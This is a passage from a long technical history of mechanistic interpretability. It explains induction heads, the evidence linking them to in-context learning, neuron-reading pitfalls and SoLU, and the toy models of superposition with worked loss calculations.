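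The diagram was wrong, as Olah explained in a correction later added to the page. The team's library multiplied the matrices in a different order to save time. This doesn't change the non-zero eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm, which can be zero for AB when it is not for BA. The library had accidentally computed a quantity that responds strongly to the pairing of heads described below and filters out other kinds of composition. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but also shows that two of the second-layer heads rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-layer model was therefore less simple than the paper had claimed.

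### The mechanism of induction heads

The second-layer heads in these pairs are induction heads. In a text of the form A B … A, an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises the score of B as the next token. A one-layer model can copy only tokens that usually follow the current one, whereas an induction head uses the token that followed the current one earlier in the same text.

Its QK circuit cannot do this by comparing tokens alone. The head has to attend to B, but the current token is A, and the embedding of B contains no information about what came before it. The previous-token head supplies that information, in two steps:

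1. At the position of B, the first-layer head attends to the token before it, A, and adds a version of A's embedding to the stream. The vector at that position now represents B and, in a different subspace, the fact that A came before it.
2. At the second A, the induction head in the second layer computes its query from A. Its key at the position of B picks up the mark left by the first-layer head. The two match, so the head attends to B, and its OV circuit copies B into the prediction.

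The paper's main example is the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, where the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into " D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears a second time, an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and predicts it again. If the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

In the equations the match appears as one term of the expanded QK circuit:

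W_Eᵀ W_QK^h₂ W_OV^h₁ W_E

Here h₁ is the previous-token head and h₂ is the induction head. The matrix compares the current token with the token before each possible source token. For induction, the scores should be high when these two tokens match, so the matrix should have mostly positive eigenvalues, as a copying matrix does.

Elhage and colleagues tested the account in two ways. First, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens from the vocabulary, repeated three times. Such text is very different from the training data, and the order of its tokens has no ordinary statistics for a model to exploit. The induction heads still attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one. This is strong evidence of the heads' behavior, but it does not show the mechanism behind it.

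To test the mechanism, the team plotted every head by how positive the eigenvalues were in its OV circuit and in the QK term above. All the induction heads fell in the extreme corner where both were positive. They considered whether this was circular, since they had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition. They argued that it was not, because strong composition could just as easily have produced negative eigenvalues.

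In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, measured how much of an induction head's behavior the simple account explains, which neither test does. They studied a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, and looked only at predictions after tokens that often make induction useful. The model's loss, its average prediction error, was 0.160 on these predictions. It rose to 0.213 when they fed the induction heads an unrelated text. They then gave the induction heads the right text only along the paths that matter in the simple account, and the unrelated text along the others. If the account were complete, the loss would return to 0.160.

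The account closed only 35% of the gap, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. When each part was tested separately, restricting the values to the current token's embedding closed 90%, and restricting the keys to the previous-token head closed 79%. Restricting the queries to the embedding was the weakest part, closing only 51%. The induction heads drew on the last three tokens, not just one, which lets them respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match. They also used several first-layer heads that attend to the current token and to earlier copies of it. An account with these additions closed 86% of the gap. A looser one, which left the relevant first-layer heads untouched, closed 91% but explained less about how they worked.

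The result supports the two-step mechanism as the core of induction, but shows that the paper's minimal version leaves out much of what even a small model does. Elhage and colleagues had called this version the minimal way to build an induction head, and had noted that other two-layer models match tokens further back. The corrected diagram also suggests that the minimal version is incomplete.

### MLPs, normalization and position

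The framework's largest omission is the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. It can explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads exchange information with MLP layers. Path expansion stops at the neurons' activation function because that function is not linear. Researchers can still work out from the weights which tokens excite a neuron in a one-layer model, directly or through each head, but this helps little when the neuron has no clear meaning.

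*Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (2023) offered a theoretical way around the problem by proving that an MLP layer equals a sum of very small attention heads, one per neuron, with an unusual rule about which tokens each head may attend to. Methods for attention-only models then apply to the whole network. But in a model whose stream has 768 dimensions, an MLP layer of the usual size would become 4 × 768 = 3,072 heads alongside the original 12. The non-linearity also moves into the attention patterns, which the framework explains least well, and the heads are no easier to interpret than the neurons they replace.

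Layer normalization raises a smaller difficulty. Before each layer reads from the stream, a transformer subtracts the average of the vector's numbers, divides by their spread, multiplies by learned weights and adds a bias. Every step except the division is the same for all inputs, so researchers can fold those steps into the neighbouring matrices. The division scales the vector by an amount that depends on the text. Elhage and colleagues treated this amount as a changing weight on each path, which makes it hard to compare the importance of paths that pass through different layers. They suggested training future models with a kind of normalization that uses fixed values once training ends.

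The framework also covers position only briefly. The team's models added positional information only when computing queries and keys, which kept it out of the residual stream. Many later models use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. *RoVE* (2026) repeats the one-layer expansion for such a model and finds that the attention pattern depends on the distance between two tokens, while the OV circuit remains one fixed matrix. It proposes an architecture that rotates the values as well, so that what a head copies can also vary with distance.

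### What researchers still used in 2025 and 2026

The frozen attention patterns became the basis of Anthropic's method for tracing a model's steps. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP layers of a language model with transcoders, small networks trained to give the same output as an MLP layer using a few active features out of many. They then froze the attention patterns and the divisions in the normalization. With these frozen, features interact linearly on any one prompt, and the virtual weight between two features is a sum over every path through the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits. *Circuit Tracing* credits the 2021 paper for both the freezing and an early version of the extension to MLP layers. When the paper's largest transcoder for an 18-layer model replaced the MLP layers, the most likely next token matched the original model's in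 half of the test cases.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't explain them. If a model picks answer B in a multiple-choice question because a head attends to B, the graph shows that B's token influenced the answer but not why the head attended to it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by going back to the QK circuit. They wrote both vectors in the attention score xᵢᵀW_QKxⱼ as sums of features, which turns the score into a sum with one term for each pair of features.

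They tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", after which the model predicts "Sally". Early heads attended from "Sally" back to "Aunt" and marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", later heads attended to tokens with that mark. When the researchers removed the features for aunts' and uncles' names from the keys of these later heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". These are the same two steps as in 2021, but the heads match concepts, not just identical tokens. The method still does not explain how tokens compete in the softmax, and researchers have to look for the important inhibitory effects by hand.

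A head in the same model shows the separate roles of the two circuits especially clearly. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) traced this to the head's QK circuit, which matched the vowel sounds of the two words. The OV circuit copied the line break, as in an ordinary induction head.

Other researchers found the induction circuit in masked diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in using the text on both sides instead of writing from left to right. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) analyzes six of these models and finds two kinds of induction head, one that relies on previous-token heads and one that relies on heads attending to the next token. The matching term in the QK circuit contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the attention score, and every other term contributed less than 2.4.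 Copying was less clean, and in one representative head the copied token received the highest score for only about one in five source tokens.

Researchers disagree about which circuit is harder to understand. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) treats the QK circuit as already readable, because anyone can plot an attention pattern, and redesigns the OV circuit to make it readable too. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a note from Anthropic, instead describes how attention patterns form as the main unsolved problem. Both can be right, since a plot shows where a head attends but not why. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) is also motivated by the lack of tools for explaining why a model attends to a token. It splits the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts.

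The paper's choice of the single head as the unit of analysis has held up less well. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that does three unrelated things: it helps measure line length, connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and connects the pieces of long words. Jermyn and colleagues found the opposite problem, one function spread over several heads. They trained two kinds of transcoders for attention layers, one in which each feature could use any mixture of heads and one that tied each feature to a single head. The tied version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy.

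They also found signs that where information moves and what moves depend on each other, so it is better to study them together. This is consistent with the algebra of 2021, in which the two circuits of a single head separate exactly, but it means that the meaningful units may be combinations of heads, each with its own characteristic source and content. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reaches a similar picture by splitting the weight matrices of attention layers into smaller parts. Some of the parts that carry values belong to no particular head, and the paper leaves open whether parts in different layers combine into something like the virtual attention heads of 2021.

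## 2022: induction heads in larger models, and neurons that resisted reading

The induction heads the team described in December 2021 were in two-layer models without MLPs, which were small enough for it to work out the mechanism from the weights. It could not do this for larger models, so for its next paper it collected indirect evidence by following models through training, altering their architecture, and removing attention heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning is a model's ability to use the text in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, a model shown a few English sentences with their French translations can often translate a new English sentence.

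Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. One is few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model gets a task right after a handful of worked examples. The other compares how well the model predicts early and late tokens in ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues chose the second because it does not depend on a choice of tasks. Their score is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. They gave the loss in nats, which are based on natural logarithms, so if the loss is 0.4 nats lower at token 500, the model typically gives the right token about e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as much probability there as at token 50.

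The team also needed a definition of an induction head that would work in any model, since MLP layers made its earlier weight-based tests much harder to apply. It based the definition on its 2021 test with repeated random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's score (copying). The definition does not specify a mechanism, and in GPT-2 the team saw signs of a different one, in which an earlier head finds the position where the current token last occurred and the induction head then attends to the position after it.

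### A bump in the loss curve

The study covered 34 models. Some were small, with one to six layers, and the team trained these with and without MLPs. Others were full-scale language models, ranging from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly, at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. For the large models, this was 1–2% of the way through. Before this window, the loss at token 500 was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at token 50. Afterwards the gap was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window. The change was visible as a bump in the overall loss curve, where the loss briefly fell faster. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, had no bump and never learned much from context.

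Olsson and colleagues also used the opening of the first Harry Potter novel to see which predictions changed. After the window, a model was much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which appears several times in the passage. It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". An induction head would produce both changes.

The timing is still only a correlation. The team itself noted that the window might be when a model learns to combine layers through the residual stream in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once. It also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each full-scale model during training, against 200 for each small one, so two changes in a large model could seem simultaneous when they were not. It ruled out some simpler explanations. The window did not coincide with a scheduled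 change in the training settings, and it also appeared when the team trained small models on a different dataset.

### What the team showed by intervening

For a stronger test, the team changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In the altered models, each head could use the previous token's key directly, without help from an earlier head:

new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

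Here kⱼ is the key at position j, and σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns for each head. If σ(α) is 0, the key at B comes entirely from the preceding token, A, so a single head can find B by looking for A. With this change, one-layer models learned from context, and two-layer models did so earlier than before. This is good evidence that matching on the previous token is enough to produce the jump in small models, but it doesn't rule out that large models can produce it another way.

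The most direct evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations, in which the team removed one head at a time from a trained model and measured the model's in-context learning score again. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. Removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, but the team considered this only suggestive of how much the heads contributed, because some in-context learning might depend on heads and MLP layers working together. The team did not run ablations on its full-scale models, where each test takes more compute and there are more heads to test, so its causal evidence covers only models with up to six layers.

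For large models, the team relied partly on examples. In its 13-billion-parameter model, it found three heads that met its definition of an induction head and seemed to do more than copy. One repeated text literally. Another, given the same sentence in English, French and German, attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation came next. The third worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These heads suggest that induction can work on similar meanings as well as identical tokens, but three selected heads cannot show how much of a model's in-context learning works this way.

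Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. A dash marks cases they did not grade.

| Line of argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear at the same time in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
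| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
| Some induction heads do more abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism should help with later tokens | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Small and large models look alike on every measure | – | – | Analogy |

The team graded its evidence higher for the weaker claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning. It rated its best evidence for that claim as strong and causal in both kinds of small model, and as medium in large ones.

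Readers should have been cautious about the in-context learning score, because after the training window in which induction heads formed, it was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gained most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text, which the score misses because it compares tokens 50 and 500. Removing most heads other than induction heads raised measured in-context learning. The team attributed this to the damaged model predicting ordinary text worse, which left more for the context to make up.

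### Which heads matter for few-shot learning?

Later researchers tested whether the result held for few-shot accuracy, the measure that Olsson and colleagues had set aside. By then, function-vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task, were a rival explanation. To find such heads, researchers shuffle the answers in prompts that contain worked examples, so that the examples no longer define a task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task.

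Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads on each measure did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But the measures were correlated, and function-vector heads usually scored higher on induction than about 90% of all heads. Removing the strongest induction heads may therefore also remove some that carry task information.

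Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by removing each kind of head while sparing the strongest heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it a lot. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect. On the 2022 measure, however, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

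This explains most of the conflict with the 2022 paper, which had measured something different. It also undermines the paper's broader suggestion about large models, at least if in-context learning means learning a task from examples. But Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training, and that none changed in the other direction. They speculated that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a model learn the more complex one.

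The balance also depends on how engineers build a model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters to two that reuse layers. One of these grew during training by duplicating its own layers, and the other ran a block of eight layers twice. Removing the strongest induction heads harmed few-shot performance and the prediction of late tokens more in these two models than in the ordinary one, although function-vector heads remained important. The looped model also shows the weakness of the 2022 score. Its predictions improved more between early and late tokens than the ordinary model's did, but they were worse on both.

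Two other experiments from 2026 support a role for induction heads, though not an exclusive one. *Reading Without a Reader* removed the strongest induction head from each of eight small open models and found that this head contributes to copying from context, but removing the MLP layer at the same depth had a similar or larger effect. In the smallest model, removing the head changed the score by 1.41, and removing the MLP layer changed it by 2.16. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* removed the strongest prefix-matching heads from SpiritLM, a speech and text model, and found that in-context learning dropped substantially. The study chose these heads by prefix matching, so some of the drop may come from heads that also carry task information.

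### Top examples can mislead

Unlike attention heads, MLP layers could not be studied without knowing what their neurons meant. The obvious first step was to look at dataset examples, as the Circuits team had done for images.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google showed how interpreting a neuron from its top-scoring sentences can go wrong in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and they called each number a neuron. They took 624,712 sentences from four collections: one of questions from Quora, two of text from Wikipedia and one of novels. For any neuron, they could then list the ten sentences with the highest values in each collection.

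The top Quora sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia collections described events on particular dates, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Each list on its own would have supported a confident interpretation.

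To find out how common this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was random or a list of top examples. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. A neuron's pattern often changed with the collection, and neurons had 2.5 different patterns on average. Random directions in the 768-dimensional space did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of sets.

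Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion mainly to the geometry of the space. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences that lie furthest in any given direction therefore tend to be neighbours, so they resemble one another even if the direction means nothing. The annotators probably also imagined some of the patterns, since the most generous annotator found almost three times as many per set as the strictest.

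The researchers still found evidence that some directions are meaningful. They checked whether words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. This happened in all four collections for 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs they tested, far more than chance would produce. A direction can therefore be meaningful even when its top examples don't reveal its meaning.

This result applies only partly to MLP neurons. BERT's final vector is more like a residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so it is unsurprising that random directions did equally well. The warning about narrow datasets still applies, and later researchers took it seriously. For example, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tried to avoid the problem by studying neurons that promote one particular next token, and also checked that the top examples came from at least two different sources of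 text.

### An activation function designed for interpretability

Anthropic's team had its own reason to distrust neurons in language models, since many of them were polysemantic. In June 2022, it tried to change the neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in the MLP layers with one they called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of totals for all the neurons in the layer. SoLU multiplies each total by its softmax share, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. For example, totals of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0).

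This should favour features that line up with single neurons. Consider two features of equal length, (2, 0, 0, 0), which uses one neuron, and (1, 1, 1, 1), which is spread over four. For the first, the active neuron's share is about 0.71, so the output has a length of about 1.4. For the second, each neuron's share is 0.25, so the output is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which has a length of 0.5. A network can therefore pass on a stronger signal by using one neuron.

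On its own, SoLU made neurons seem much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models that were 30–50% smaller. The team then added a layer normalization after the activation function, which recovered almost all of the lost performance. With this change, SoLU models from 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters, performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size.

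To measure interpretability, three of the researchers rated 60 SoLU neurons and 60 ordinary ones at each of five model sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, the rater spent one to two minutes on about 20 pieces of text that strongly activated it, and marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

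In models of up to 40 layers, the raters marked about 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable, against about 35% of ordinary ones. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 42% and 33%, a difference of about five neurons with 60 of each kind rated, which could easily be chance. The team did not know why the benefit shrank, but suggested that neurons in larger models might represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognize. It also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra normalization but not SoLU. The share marked interpretable was about halfway between the shares for SoLU and ordinary neurons, so the activation function did not account for the whole gain.

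Blind rating guards against favouritism but not the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues described, because raters saw only text on which the neuron fired strongly. A neuron that responds to one thing at high activations and to many others at low ones would still seem interpretable to them. The team later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure for this reason, especially for designs that encourage strong activations to have a single meaning.

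SoLU gave the team its first real insight into what MLP layers do. In a one-layer model, the team found a neuron that fires on text in base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. The neuron's output weights raised the scores of similar mixed-case strings and lowered those of English words, so its effect matched its apparent meaning. In larger models, neurons in the early layers often reassembled words from tokens. One fired on the "ing" at the end of "Trending", and three others fired on the word "die" only in German, Dutch or Afrikaans. Middle layers had more abstract neurons, including one for numbers that count people. Late layers broke words back into tokens. For example, one neuron fired on "st" and raised the score of "rag", which helps spell "stragglers".

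### Hidden features and the question of superposition

The added layer normalization can undo SoLU's shrinking of features that are spread over many neurons. Its division step gives the same result for (0.2, 0, 0.1, 0) as for (2, 0, 1, 0), so it can enlarge a shrunken feature again whenever nothing stronger is active. Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models had two tiers of features, one that lined up with neurons and was easy to see, and another that stayed in small activations, where someone looking at the SoLU neurons would miss it, until the normalization restored it for later layers.

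One researcher tested this on a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description, using activations from before and after the normalization. Among the weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the normalization than before. The sorting was informal, not blinded, and limited to one neuron, but the result matched the team's impression of others. SoLU made some features easier to read but probably made others harder to read than in an ordinary model, and researchers might mistakenly think they had found everything.

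The pattern fitted the idea of superposition from *Zoom In*. If networks do better by representing more features than they have neurons, then an activation function that discourages this should hurt performance, and a way around the restriction should restore it. Both happened. The team called this the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition over other explanations of polysemantic neurons. It was not decisive, because the team had originally added the normalization to fix problems with the scale of activations, which could explain part of the recovery.

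In 2020, Olah and colleagues had hoped either to unfold trained networks or to train networks without polysemantic neurons. SoLU suggested that the second approach was harder than it looked, because training seemed to produce a way around the restriction. To judge either approach, the team needed to know when networks use superposition and how they arrange features. This was hard to study in a language model, because nobody has a list of its true features to compare with. Elhage, Hume and their colleagues turned instead to networks small enough that they could choose the features themselves.

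## September 2022: how a small network stores more features than it has dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress a list of made-up features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. The weights showed which features the network had kept and how much they overlapped.

### The model and its loss

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In most of the experiments the activation probability p is the same for every feature, and the features are independent of one another. The network computes

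h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has m rows and n columns, with m smaller than n, so h holds fewer numbers than x. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stands for feature i in the m-dimensional space. To recover feature i, the network takes the dot product of h with Wᵢ, adds a bias bᵢ and replaces a negative result with zero. Training adjusts W and b to lower the loss

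L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

averaged over many inputs. The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts.

This set-up assumes three things about real features. They are sparse, since most positions in an image contain no curve and most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King. They outnumber the neurons. They also differ in usefulness, so a detector for floppy ears helps an ImageNet classifier more than many others do. The team thought of x as the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. This matched its working definition of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which the researchers admitted was slightly circular.

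*Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* explains why the network uses the same matrix in both steps. If the columns of W all had length 1 and were perpendicular, Wᵀ would undo W exactly. With more columns than dimensions, they cannot all be perpendicular, but Wᵀ is still a good choice if they nearly are. Reusing W also makes the result easy to read, because the n × n table WᵀW contains the dot product of every pair of directions. A diagonal entry near 1 means the network stores the feature, and an off-diagonal entry measures the interference between two features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this interference as distortion that comes with greater capacity.

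The model is also a convenient test for new methods because the experimenter knows the features in advance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses it to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The method should find one mechanism per feature, each a column of W.

### Why the ReLU matters

Without the ReLU, the network keeps only the m most important features. The researchers explained this by adapting a result by Saxe and colleagues on linear networks, in which the loss behaves like

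Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

"Toy Models of Superposition" calls the left-hand sum "feature benefit" because it shrinks as the network stores more features at full length. The right-hand sum is "interference", which grows when the features' directions overlap.

With two features of importance 1 and a single dimension, W = [1, 0] drops the second feature and has a loss of 1. W = [1, −1] stores both, but each interferes fully with the other, so the loss is 2. Splitting the dimension evenly, with W = [0.71, 0.71], adds 0.5 from incomplete storage and 0.5 from interference, for a loss of 1 again. Sharing therefore never beats dropping a feature, and if one feature matters more than the other, the best solution gives it the whole dimension. In general, no matter how sparse the features are, the linear model finds the same solution as principal component analysis (PCA), a standard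 method that summarizes data by the few directions in which they vary most.

To see what the ReLU changes, the team grouped the inputs by how many features are active. With five features and p = 0.05, about 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have exactly one, and only 2% have more. The rarer the features, the more the loss depends on inputs with a single active feature. When that feature has the value 1, the loss terms for all the features add up to

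Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The ReLU now acts on the interference between features. If two features have directions with a negative dot product and only one is active, the active one pushes the other's output below zero, and the ReLU correctly sets that output to zero. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference.

Five features arranged as a regular pentagon in two dimensions show both effects. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and have a dot product of −0.81. When one feature is fully active, the ReLU raises the outputs of the two distant features from −0.81 to zero, but the two neighbours each show a false activation of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would remove these false activations but would also cut the active feature's output from 1 to 0.69.

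Longer vectors only partly make up for this. If each vector has a squared length of 1.45 and each bias is −0.45, an activation of 1 comes back as 1 and its neighbours stay at zero. But an activation of 0.5 comes back as 0.28, and anything below about 0.31 comes back as zero. The trained pentagons did have slightly negative biases and vectors longer than 1. The bias also supplies the average value of a feature as a guess when the network does not store that feature at all.

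Trained networks followed this logic. With five features of differing importance in two dimensions and p = 1, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and did not represent the other three, as a linear model would. At p = 0.2 it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At p = 0.1 it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in five dimensions behaved similarly. As p fell, superposition appeared first among the less important features and later among the most important ones.

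### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with n = 2 and m = 1, is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose first that the biases are zero. If W = [1, 0], the network recovers feature 1 perfectly and always outputs zero for feature 2. The average square of a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1 is 1/3, and feature 2 is active with probability p, so dropping it costs

I₂ · p/3

If W = [1, −1], then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). An input of (0.6, 0) gives h = 0.6 and comes back intact. With both features active, an input of (0.6, 0.2) gives h = 0.4 and comes back as (0.4, 0). Both outputs are wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two inputs. The average square of the smaller of two such random numbers is 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so storing the pair costs

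(I₁ + I₂) · p²/6

Superposition therefore has the lower loss when

p < 2·I₂ / (I₁ + I₂)

The loss from dropping a feature is proportional to p, while the loss from superposition is proportional to p². If both features have importance 1 and p = 0.1, dropping feature 2 gives a loss of 0.033 and storing both gives 0.0033. If feature 2 has an importance of 0.1 instead, superposition gives the lower loss only when p is below 0.18. Above that, the damage that feature 2 does to feature 1 outweighs the benefit of storing feature 2.

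A fitted bias shifts the threshold because the network can output the average value p/2 for the dropped feature. This reduces the loss from dropping it to I₂ · (p/3 − p²/4). If the pair keeps its bias of zero, superposition has the lower loss when p is below 4·I₂ / (2·I₁ + 5·I₂). If feature 2 is more important, the same reasoning applies with the features swapped. The table gives the thresholds for I₁ = 1.

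| Importance of feature 2 | Threshold for p, zero bias | Threshold for p, fitted bias for the dropped feature | Best of these options above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.16 | Drop feature 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 | Drop feature 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.57 | Drop either one |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.44 | Drop feature 1 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.16 | Drop feature 1 |

### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues plotted this comparison as a phase diagram, like the charts that show when water is ice, liquid or steam. One axis is the importance of feature 2, from 0.1 to 10, and the other is the activation probability, from 1 down to 0.01. The network may ignore feature 2, give it its own dimension, or store it in superposition with feature 1. Superposition occurs when the activation probability is low, and it extends to higher probabilities when the two features are about equally important.

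The team then trained ten networks at each point of the diagram, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the others. The trained networks showed the same three regions. The theoretical boundaries are sharp because the loss curves of the different solutions cross. At the crossing, the best solution jumps from [1, 0] to [1, −1] without passing through anything in between. Physicists call this a first-order phase change. The same analysis for three features in two dimensions also gave sharp boundaries.

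The comparison covers only a few fixed values of W. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the paper, solved the loss exactly for all weights, with no bias. He found that in places the best weights move smoothly as p changes, which explains a blurry patch where the three regions meet. He also found a solution that the team had missed, in which both weights are about 0.71. The network then stores the sum of the two features and returns half of that sum for each. This works well when both features are active but badly when only one is. Gerraty (2023) calculated in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS* that, when the features are equally important, this solution has a lower loss than the antipodal pair for p above about 0.58. With equal importance and zero bias, dropping a feature is never the best choice.

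The diagram also depends on how the network is trained. Many training recipes include a penalty on large weights, and *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* repeats the calculation with one. The penalty shrinks the region of superposition because [1, −1] has twice the squared weight of [1, 0]. With the penalty, rarity favours superposition only up to a point, because a new region appears at low p where the network stores neither feature, as neither appears often enough to justify the penalty on its weight.

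### Fractions of a dimension

With more features, superposition takes more than one form. The team trained networks with n = 400 equally important features and m = 30 dimensions at many values of p. A column of W has a length close to 1 if the network stores the feature and close to 0 if it does not, so the sum of all the squared weights, ‖W‖²_F, roughly counts the stored features. The number of dimensions per stored feature is then

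D* = m / ‖W‖²_F

As p fell, D* stayed near 1 at first, then near 1/2 over a wide range of p, instead of declining steadily. At 1/2, the network stored about 60 features in 30 dimensions, all in antipodal pairs. The number of input features made little difference as long as it was much larger than m, and doubling m doubled the number of features stored.

To see how much space each feature has, the researchers defined its dimensionality as

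Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum over j includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how fully the network stores the feature, and the denominator how many features share its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself has Dᵢ = 1. For vectors of length 1 in regular arrangements, the values are:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Sum in the denominator | Dᵢ |
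|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 × 0.11 = 1.33 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5 | 2/5 |

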